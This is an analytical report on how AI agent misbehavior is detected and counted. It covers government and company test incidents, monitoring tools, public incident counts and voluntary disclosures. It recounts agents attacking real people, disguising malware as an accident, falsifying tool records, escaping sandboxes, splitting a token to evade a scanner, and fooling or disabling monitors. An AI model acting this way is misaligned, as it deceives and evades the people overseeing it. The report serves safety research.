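A developer that keeps and reads every transcript may still fail to recognize what an agent has done, especially when the agent acts covertly. Whether a monitor can detect covert action depends on the trace it leaves. Some agents deceive only an outsider, such as the owner of a website, and describe the deception openly in their own reasoning. Others leave a transcript that would mislead its reader too.

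| Trace | Example | What could reveal the act |
|---|---|---|
| A plain record that nobody reads | OpenAI's agents discussed the Hugging Face attack openly in chains of thought that no monitor was reading | Almost any competent reader |
| A record that looks like ordinary work | An agent copies the answer to a programming task from the project's stored history | A reader who knows the context, or a comparison with other agents |
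| A record that does not match what happened | OpenAI's agents falsified their own tool records in July 2026 | A second record, made outside the agent's reach |
| No record that the developer can reach | An agent runs on a customer's own hardware | The customer, a victim or a bystander |

Reading transcripts more carefully helps monitors catch misbehavior when the evidence is there, whether it is obvious or looks like ordinary work, but it can't recover information that is missing or misstated in the transcript.

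### A plain record: 122 hacking tests in Britain

For most incidents, the public learns about the bad runs but not the total number of runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published both numbers for one exercise in late July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models tried to break into two simulated computer networks in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organizations. AISI has found no resulting harm.

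The models acted this way in 10 of 122 runs (8.2 percent), but the rate varied widely by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 36 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3 percent). The other five models never did so in their 44 runs, though by the rule of three their true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent.

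Even that wide interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes the runs were independent, but one agent left public instructions and account details that later agents found and used. The 19 actions are even less independent, since most came from one sustained effort by one agent.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible unless the agent went beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to misbehave, though some agents misbehaved even when they had instructions for solving the task properly. The 8.2 percent figure therefore holds for this exercise but can't be applied to customers' agents.

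Nobody was watching the runs live. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. As far as AISI's account shows, the alert led staff to one bad run, and reviewers found evidence of the other nine in the transcripts only because they checked every run. AISI has since scanned around 40,000 older transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

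### Reasoning that excuses the act

In the worst of the runs, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. When another GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote its code history and called the malicious part an accident, according to the news site The Record.

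On October 23, AISI and Anthropic published separate reviews of this run. Both relied on replays, in which researchers restart a model from a point in the original transcript, often after changing what it has been told, and see what it does next.

In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The Mythos 5 rate fell to 13 percent when researchers edited the agent's notes before the attack to warn that it could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, and explicit proof that the developers were real raised this to 5 percent. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that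 Anthropic calls the effect "momentum" because the agent took its own progress notes as evidence that somebody had already validated its approach.

AISI's replays used simulated responses, so they affected no outsiders. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the agent's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Yet after about four, when asked directly, it usually said that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped most of the attacks, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

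AISI's result looks worse than Anthropic's fall from 83 to 13 percent, probably because AISI intervened later, when the agent had already settled on the attack. Anthropic also found warnings nearly useless at that stage.

The most important result for monitoring is that only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. A monitor that searches chains of thought for such reasoning would miss the rest. When models did consider the harm, they often added that the target was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers keep such files too.

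An excuse like this can also keep a monitor from flagging misbehavior. Anthropic's monitor would probably have accepted one in the earlier incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the GitHub attack immediately. That may well be right, since fake identities are much easier to notice than a doubtful inference, but Anthropic already knew about the attack when it made that judgment.

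The replays also suggest having a separate copy of the model judge the agent's actions. If a model attacks even though it answers direct questions correctly, a copy with no task to finish may judge the attack better than the agent did. How well this works will depend on what the copy is asked. Six of seven models showed a gap between their answers and their behavior when Järviniemi and colleagues asked about harm, but the gap was clear in only three when they asked just whether the maintainer was real.

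### Hodoscope: finding misbehavior without a list of offenses

An AI judge can miss misbehavior that it has not been told to look for. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair known software faults. Some agents had been looking up the finished repair in the project's history of changes. The researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, which rated it unsuspicious and called it "a routine investigation step". After they described the trick, the same model recognized the problem at once. This was one action and one judge, so it does not show how often such misses happen.

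Hodoscope, the researchers' tool, only prioritizes what a person should read and leaves the judgment to that person. A model summarizes each tool call in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, and omits project-specific names. Software then turns the summaries into embeddings, as in Clio, and places them on a two-dimensional map where similar actions lie close together.

The runs must come in at least two groups, such as runs by different models on the same test. For each group g, the software estimates the density f_g(p), which is how heavily the group's actions cluster around a point p on the map. It then subtracts the average density of the other groups. With K groups, the difference is

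Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] × Σ f_h(p),

where the sum runs over every group h other than g. A high value marks something that this group does and the others rarely do. The reviewer opens a few actions from such an area and decides whether they are cheating or just a different way of working.

In three trials, Zhong and colleagues mapped more than 63,000 agent actions, all from evaluations. They made one new discovery, in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the designers removed from a project. The map showed a cluster of actions in which a model called MiniMax-M2.5 looked up the project's history and, it turned out, copied the original code. After the test's maintainers closed this loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent, and four other models each lost about 12 points. In the other two trials, they found only kinds of cheating that were already public.

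| Test | Cheating actions, as a share of the group's actions | Actions read to reach the first case, in random order | With Hodoscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 6 | 1 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 29 | 3 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 91 | 4 |

If a share s of actions is bad, someone reading in random order needs to read about 1/s actions to find the first bad one. This gives 6, 30 and 91, which are close to the random-order numbers. Hodoscope therefore saves the most work when misbehavior is uncommon but still frequent enough to form a cluster.

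The tool is much less useful for catching a single act of misbehavior. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehavior in very few runs may form no visible cluster, a weakness Clio shares. The tool's advantage also shrinks if every group cheats equally often, because the subtraction then cancels the signal. But it is cheap enough for routine use. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, or roughly $3,000 per million, and older, weaker models performed about as well.

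### Asking models to report themselves

Another approach is to give the model a way to report its own misbehavior. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 150 short cases, much simpler than an agent's usual work. In 100 of them, a math or science question came with a hint at the answer, and half of these hints looked like leaked material. The other 50 were requests for advice, with stored personal facts about the user.

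Each model had one tool that opened a channel to an AI monitor and another that opened a channel to a human. To use either, the model had to state what it had done wrong and how serious the misbehavior was. Two other tools closed the channels. Afterwards, GPT-5 read the whole session and decided which cases had warranted a report.

When the tools were optional, models filed an average of about 16 reports for every 100 warranted cases. Requiring at least one tool call raised the figure to about 87, and tying the model's final evaluation to a tool call raised it to about 147. In that last condition, reports outnumbered warranted cases, so many of the additional reports were false alarms and the figures don't measure recall.

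Across all conditions, models reported 478 cases that GPT-5 rated as medium or high in severity, but they labeled 474 of them low. These figures, from Golchin and Wetter's appendix, support a narrower claim than their most striking one, that models never reported high-severity misbehavior. Staff who opened every report would have found these cases, while staff who sorted reports by the model's own rating would have put nearly all of them last. The practical lesson is to ignore the rating, which is easier than getting a model to report at all.

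In a version with four monitors, the models mostly chose the AI or a junior human and almost never the most senior one. Golchin and Wetter conclude that models prefer the most lenient monitor. That is plausible, but the models had labeled almost everything as minor, so they may have chosen junior monitors for the same reason people take minor matters to junior staff. Some models also turned monitoring off. When the researchers made a model's first two calls to its chosen tool fail in the two-monitor version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this in 47 percent of runs, while Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost never did.

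Some of what the models failed to report may also not have been misbehavior. In the advice cases, GPT-5 counted it as misbehavior if the model tailored its recommendation to a personal attribute, such as being 68 years old, which many financial advisers would consider good practice. A model that doesn't classify its answer as misbehavior won't report it, but that isn't concealment. The 16 percent therefore partly measures how often the models' classifications matched GPT-5's.

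Even so, the result fits METR's finding that no agent in the July transcripts it searched had tried to alert a human. Training agents to report their own scheming may help. Golchin and Wetter cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which agents trained this way left less of their scheming undetected than comparable outside monitors did. The method would still depend on the agent's cooperation, which is least certain for the acts it has the strongest incentive to hide.

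### When a model recognizes the test

Experiments can mislead if the model suspects that it is in one, because it may then behave better or worse than it otherwise would, depending on what it thinks the test is for. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that never attacked in AISI's replays. After reading its transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from the model noticing more often that somebody might be testing its alignment. Mythos 5, by contrast, had attacked its targets because it believed they were simulated.

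AISI's researchers recommend that evaluators take misbehavior seriously even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. Some models also write this in real use, where misbehavior based on the same belief would do real damage. It's harder to decide how evaluators should treat good behavior in a test the model has recognized, because they can't observe what it would have done otherwise.

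This problem was worst with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their replay results because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the conclusions. In September 2026, OpenAI also said that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Neither fact suggests that Astra is concealing misbehavior. But a developer that can no longer rely on chains of thought loses its best evidence of what an agent knew. Hodoscope and system-call recorders would still work, but they show only what the agent did.

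Tests before release can also be too short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The review missed the most concerning behavior, which appeared only later and was caught by monitoring during internal use. This case does not show how much the monitoring missed.

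### What planted cases can measure

Measuring a monitor's recall directly requires knowing how many cases of misbehavior there were to find. Testers can plant a known number of cases among ordinary runs and count how many the monitor flags.

Tasks in ImpossibleBench have no honest solution, so any agent that passes has cheated, and researchers know which runs a monitor should flag. Zhong and colleagues gave four AI monitors general instructions to look for cheating. With monitors set to wrongly flag 5 percent of honest runs, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86 percent of the cheating, GPT-4.1 caught 36 percent and GPT-4o-mini caught none.

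The researchers then added six examples of cheating to the instructions. GPT-4.1 improved to 44 percent, but GPT-5.4-mini dropped to 58 percent, perhaps because it focused on the patterns in the examples and relied less on its own broader judgment. The researchers tried only one set of examples, so the size of the drop may be specific to that set. Even so, the result suggests that developers can make a monitor worse by adding each newly discovered trick to its instructions.

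Planted cases measure recall only for the kinds of misbehavior that somebody thought to plant. AgentSpy would have reported 100 percent recall if its tests had left out the one kind of attack that its rules never caught.

Let w be the share of real misbehavior that belongs to the planted kinds, and r the monitor's recall on those kinds. If planted cases are as easy to find as real ones of the same kind, overall recall lies between

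wr and wr + (1 − w),

depending on whether the monitor catches none of the other misbehavior or all of it. With r = 0.9 and w = 0.5, both invented, the true recall could be anywhere from 45 to 95 percent. Planting more cases of the same kinds gives a better estimate of r but leaves the range almost as wide. To narrow it, testers would need to know w, and nobody can count the kinds of misbehavior that nobody has thought of.

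The same limit applies to Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it was very unlikely to find an agent that quietly damaged the code it was working on without going online.

A good test would also cover the whole system, including the people who receive the alerts. In April 2026, Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of Mythos Preview, to clarify that its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Testing one component is useful, but other components may catch behavior it misses, and staff may dismiss its alerts. A test of the monitoring tool alone would have counted OpenAI's June 27 alert as a success.

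### Could some acts escape every monitor?

Some people claim that certain covert actions would escape all current monitoring. A developer's own monitoring does miss actions that leave no record the developer can access, such as those of an open-weight model running on a customer's hardware.

The claim is harder to test for acts that developers do record. A lack of detections can't settle it, because there would be none whether agents behaved perfectly or hid their misbehavior perfectly. Real incidents can't confirm it either, since every known incident is one that somebody caught. The experiments give it partial support. An AI judge overlooked the SWE-bench trick, Anthropic's monitor would probably have believed Mythos 5, and AgentSpy's rules missed a backdoor. But in each case another method, or the same model with better information, recognized the act. None of these experiments showed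 a single planted act getting past every layer of detection that a developer uses.

Sabotage that resembles an honest error is the best candidate for misbehavior that a monitor can't detect from the transcript. For example, an agent might write a security check that omits one condition. If its reasoning doesn't mention the omission, the transcript may look the same whether or not the agent meant it. If it does look the same, and one in 1,000 such faults is deliberate, the monitor should still put the chance that this one is deliberate at one in 1,000 after reading the whole transcript.

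A code reviewer may still find the fault and repair it, which prevents the harm. But the reviewer can't tell the developer from a single fault that its model is misaligned. Showing that would require a pattern over many tasks. For example, a model might make a certain mistake in 4 percent of the tasks where the mistake served some goal and in 2 percent of the others. Detecting this difference reliably would require more than 1,000 tasks of each type, and someone would first have to guess the goal.

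There is, however, a good deal of evidence that agents have so far hidden their actions badly. The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test set off the alarm by using Tor to get around restrictions. It called its malware an accident, but the maintainer refused the code again. OpenAI's agents planned their falsified tool records in plain language, and on DseWiki many of them put the company's name in their usernames. METR also considers the incidents it has catalogued catchable. AISI is less reassured by its own case, saying that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

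Public incidents overrepresent clumsy acts. AISI's ten runs are less affected by this bias because its staff examined all 122 runs instead of waiting for complaints. However, the staff could still report only what they recognized.

Skill at concealment probably develops gradually, so before any model can hide its actions perfectly, others should come close and fail. Searches as large as Anthropic's should turn up some of those near misses, but most of what they have found is crude. This also makes a large amount of well-hidden misbehavior by today's models unlikely, at least for acts such as break-ins and false identities. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage that resembles honest error, because a developer who found a failed attempt would probably have recorded it as a bug.

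## Counting incidents from public posts

When an agent misbehaves, the customer using it is usually the first person in a position to notice, and some customers post screenshots. *Scheming in the wild*, published in April 2026, reports a systematic search for such posts on X. Three researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, carried out the search with funding from AISI. They tried to exclude tests and experiments, so the paper is one of the few large collections of evidence about AI that customers are using. It covers chatbots as well as agents.

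The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. But a case can count if the system either acted against its user's intentions or concealed something, so they call the cases "scheming-related incidents".

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search ran from October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026. Software collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a shared chat, and contained either a word associated with scheming, such as "bypass", or an expression of alarm, such as "yikes". A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420.

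Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images and scored the post from 0 to 9, mainly on the strength of the evidence. It rated harm on a separate scale. Only 895 posts scored 5 or higher, which generally required a transcript or screenshot that pointed to misalignment or concealment more than to an ordinary error.

Many of these posts described the same event. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days if their texts were similar enough. This combined the 112 posts about the deleted emails of Meta's alignment director into one incident. A final check covered every group of three or more posts. The researchers describe this check as manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as a tool for it, so an AI model probably did part of the work. The process produced 698 incidents.

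The final check had some errors. Five posts about Replit's coding agent count as five incidents, although the researchers' notes describe two of them as later reports of events already on the list and another as a round-up of several companies' agents. One of the events appears to be the deletion of a production database that made news in July 2025, before the search period began. A few such errors hardly affect the total, but they show that a post can appear months after the event it describes.

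### How strong the evidence is

Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74 percent) scored 5, the lowest score that qualified for inclusion. A 5 means the evidence was partial, the behavior was minor, or the post's credibility was in some doubt. Thirty incidents scored 7 or more, and none scored 9.

Two experts rated 52 posts to check Claude's scoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude's result is good, but the researchers chose the 52 posts to include clear examples, whereas fewer than one in 200 of the posts Claude scored for the study qualified. If Claude wrongly passed, for example, two irrelevant posts in every 1,000, about 365 of the 895 posts would be false alarms, and a test on 52 posts would be very unlikely to reveal that error rate.

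The researchers looked into the background of some cases but did not contact the person behind each post. Screenshots are easy to fake, unlike shared chat links. The researchers compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Nobody can verify every report, but the reports can still reveal a pattern worth investigating.

The examples from customers' use vary a great deal:

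- Claude wrote a message approving the release of a website, as if its user had sent it. It then published the site and, when confronted, claimed that the user had written the approval.
- An agent whose operator had revoked its access to Discord, a chat service, took over another agent's account and went on posting.
- An agent built with OpenClaw, free software for running personal agents, offered code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. This was the only incident that scored 8. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which had not asked for anything of the kind.

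The Discord case is the clearest example of an agent crossing a limit, if the post is accurate. Other cases look more like bugs. For example, when a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, it erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. The researchers concede that misunderstanding may explain the most damaging cases better than scheming. The 698 incidents therefore probably include many that were not misaligned behavior.

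### What users don't post

Many users don't recognize odd behavior or can't share it because of confidentiality. Others approve every action automatically and never check the result, so they have nothing to post. The search also misses posts that use none of its terms. The person harmed may not find out even when the user does. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an Australian gym member whose OpenClaw agent, without the member's knowledge, removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class so that the member could have the place. The other person had little reason to suspect an agent.

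The search's biggest gap is covert acts, because it can't find a deception that no user questioned. Several of the deceptions on the list were discovered only because a user confronted the system and it confessed. One agent failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours before admitting it. The confessions are also weak evidence of motive, because a model under pressure may agree to an explanation that its user suggests.

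### Why the count rose fivefold

The search found 65 incidents in its first 32 days and 319 in its last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Growing interest in the subject could raise the count even if the systems' behavior did not change, so the researchers compared the increase with growth in two measures of discussion. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, so incidents per such post almost tripled. The number of posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

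They also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts, which gave growth of about 47 percent a month. When the model includes both measures of discussion, its coefficient implies growth of roughly 27 percent a month. Rising discussion therefore accounts for a good part of the increase, but the rest is too large to be due to chance.

Neither measure shows how many people used agents or how much work they gave them. OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during those five months, and the researchers accept that wider use or different posting habits could explain the rise. In the earlier notation, the expected number of genuine incidents in the count is npd. All the figures in this table are invented except the two totals in the last row.

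| | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs (n) | 5,000,000 | 12,500,000 |
| Misbehavior rate (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Acts of misbehavior (np) | 500 | 1,250 |
| Chance that an act enters the count (d) | 13% | 25.5% |
| Incidents counted (npd) | 65 | 319 |

The misbehavior rate is the same in both months, but the count rises fivefold because agents do 2.5 times as much work and each act is about twice as likely to be counted. Dividing the count by the volume of discussion would not remove this effect if most of the discussion was about chatbots and barely grew with the use of agents. The chance that a user posts about an incident could easily double in a few months, for example if one famous case prompts others to share their own. The email deletion, which accounted for 112 posts, happened in the last month of the search.

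Changes in posting habits could also hide a real increase in misbehavior. If the rate doubled but users had grown so used to misbehavior that they posted half as large a share of incidents, the count would stay the same.

CLTR has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) calls July a record, though its rate of 9.9 incidents a day is almost exactly the rate in the last month of the original search. If the count had kept growing by 47 percent a month, July would have had around 1,900 incidents.

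June may also have been unusually quiet. If the Observatory's 2026 total of 1,664 runs to the end of July, the first five months averaged 240 incidents each. The Hugging Face break-in became news in July, which may have made users more alert and more willing to post. The figures look more like a jump early in the year followed by ups and downs than like steady exponential growth, though the comparison is rough because the Observatory may have changed its methods since March.

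Although the count can't show how often customers' agents override instructions and mislead their users, it is good evidence that some do. This weakens the claim that such behavior occurs only in tests.

### Databases built from news reports

Two older public databases cover a much wider range of harms, from deepfake scams to robotaxi crashes. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and its editors turn the reports, mostly news articles, into numbered entries. The editors record what a source claimed and have not investigated the event themselves, so the "reportedly" or "allegedly" in many of the titles is appropriate.

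*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the AIID added from May to July 2026. Eleven are in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, but most of those involve criminals using AI or people tricking it. Judging by their titles, only three describe an agent acting against its user's or developer's wishes. Two happened in evaluations: the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which Claude Mythos Preview posted details of a sandbox exploit on public websites. The third is the email deletion, which happened in February while a user was running the agent. The AIID added it at least two months later.

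The AIID contains only a small fraction of the incidents in *Scheming in the wild*, which is unsurprising because incidents like a deleted folder seldom make the news. Atherton also warns against treating clusters of entries as frequencies. The same batch has many entries from Kosovo because Atherton searched for older local reports there. Trends drawn from the database have the same weakness. These include the trends in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), from a project that uses language models to classify AIID reports.

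The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies more on automation. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to process news articles, and lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm). An AI model writes the summaries, and the site carries a disclaimer that its contents don't represent the OECD's official views.

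The number of entries in AIM depends partly on how journalists group events into stories. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) is a single entry that covers models from four developers that escaped during tests. Another entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), summarizes a news story about the Observatory's July count, so more than 300 incidents, mostly from ordinary use, appear in AIM as one entry.

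### What a public report leaves out

Even a case that reaches one of these databases usually lacks the evidence needed to explain it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts that evidence into three groups: activity logs, which include the chain of thought; system documentation and access; and information about the agent's tools. In the case of the deleted emails, the user had told the agent several times to stop, and it later acknowledged breaking her instructions. Readers can't tell from a public post whether the agent knowingly ignored her, but the records in the table might show this.

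| Missing record | What it could settle about the deleted emails |
|---|---|
| Log of prompts and actions, with times | Whether the stop commands reached the model before it deleted the emails |
| Chain of thought | Whether the model took note of the commands and carried on anyway |
| System configuration, such as the model version, harness and settings | Whether the harness dropped an instruction, and whether the failure recurs in a rerun |
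| Tool records, such as permissions, state and errors | Whether the deletions were already under way and could no longer be stopped |

Ezell and colleagues examine a different case, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal a user's private data. The public advisories describe the attack but omit the logs and the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether the model mistook the hidden text for a genuine request or recognized it as malicious and complied anyway. The model's chain of thought would help but wouldn't always answer the question, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

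The public databases cover cases from many companies, which allows comparison, but they don't have these records. Developers often do, within the retention limits described earlier, but only for their own systems, and they have little incentive to publish what they find. OpenAI can find the log of a problem when a user reports it with the conversation's ID. If the user only posts a screenshot on X, the public can see the problem, but the post may never be matched to its log.

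Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include redacted logs, the exact version of the system and basic facts about its tools, and that developers keep fuller records for investigators who ask. When they wrote, organisations had no secure, standard way to share such records with each other, and companies were unsure what legal liability sharing them would create.

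## What developers disclose voluntarily

Developers have agent logs and reasoning that don't appear in users' screenshots. In 2026, several developers voluntarily let outsiders examine some of this material or published accounts of what their own agents had done. Nearly all of what they disclosed comes from training, evaluations and internal use, so it reveals little about how customers' agents behave. It is better evidence of how much developers disclose, and how soon, when disclosure is voluntary.

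### METR's assessment of four companies

The broadest of these exercises is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

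METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. According to METR, the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

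METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power, so the word "motive" may overstate what it found.

The reassuring half of the conclusion also assumes that someone is investigating. A rogue deployment needs much less skill to survive if nobody has noticed it, so routine monitoring is important. METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behavior, but that its quality varied and it could fail against someone trying to disable or fool it.

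According to Charnock and colleagues, a METR researcher spent three weeks in March attacking a subset of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The researcher, acting in place of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. Nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, though, and METR thinks monitors reading them would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concludes that today's most advanced models would find it very hard to beat the monitors, because they have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. That conclusion holds only where a monitor reads the reasoning, and none did in the runs that led to the Hugging Face attack.

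### The terms of METR's access

METR discloses the terms it gave companies in return for access. Any company could withdraw without public mention until it had approved some of its own non-public information for publication, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined, disliked the results and left before then. The companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

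METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but it is a problem if flattering claims faced a lower standard, and outsiders can't check whether they did.

The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. They saw a draft one week before publication, and METR made only minor edits after that. Still, all of these terms bias the report in the companies' favor, so its finding that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment is easier to trust than its finding that they couldn't sustain a large one.

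A reader commenting on METR's announcement wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true in the spring. By September, OpenAI had to explain a break-in and Anthropic had to explain four test incidents, so both had more need for an outsider who could vouch for them.

### Forty-four incidents, all of them caught

For the same project, METR began *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue of cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In mid-June 2026, it listed 44 cases: 18 from METR's own evaluations, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany new models), three from an OpenAI blog post, and two that companies taking part in the assessment supplied anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24 cases published by Anthropic and OpenAI occurred during real use, which presumably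 includes use by the developers' own staff.

METR grades each incident on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behavior within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier, and seven of the incidents it ranks come from its own system card.

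Twenty-five incidents involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents "if applied".

An incident can enter the catalogue only if somebody has caught it. Suppose agents had committed 100 such acts, leaving readable evidence of 44 and erasing all trace of the other 56. The catalogue would contain only the 44, all of which routine monitoring could have caught. The rule of three can't give an upper limit on the missing cases, because the 44 are not a random sample of all incidents.

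The finding is only partly circular, because an agent could disable a monitor and still be found out, for example if a victim complains. Such a case could have entered the catalogue, but by June none had. This is some evidence that agents were not yet good at defeating monitors, and it fits METR's finding that they were weak at tasks requiring stealth. However, METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

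The catalogue is also a poor basis for comparing companies. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 published cases, OpenAI for three, and Google and Meta for none, most likely because Anthropic publishes more detail. A developer that published nothing would have no public cases, which gives every developer a reason to say less. The total doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, either. METR found more than 100 solutions that it considered cheating in its own evaluations, but included only the 18 incidents it found most interesting. It included published incidents only if the source described them in enough detail.

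### A public post that broke an instruction

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes a model that the company had begun using internally. The model could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI had it compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

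OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which tell entrants to submit their results on GitHub, the public code-sharing site. It spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and submitted its work. Earlier models had given up at this point.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted one of those entries while another company was testing the model. The original submission was public from the start, but outsiders could not recognize it as misbehavior because only OpenAI knew what instructions it had given its agent. Those instructions conflicted, which partly excuses the submission but not the escape from the sandbox.

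In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using an access token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. It wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and it rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating seems generous for one missed command, which would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop if it hadn't happened to time out. OpenAI doesn't publish how many actions the old and new safeguards caught, so readers can't calculate the recall of either.

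OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it restored internal access to one model several weeks earlier. On the day it published this, its responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that other agents had stored. The statement may well be accurate, because it covers only that model's internal use, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it to describe OpenAI's agents in general.

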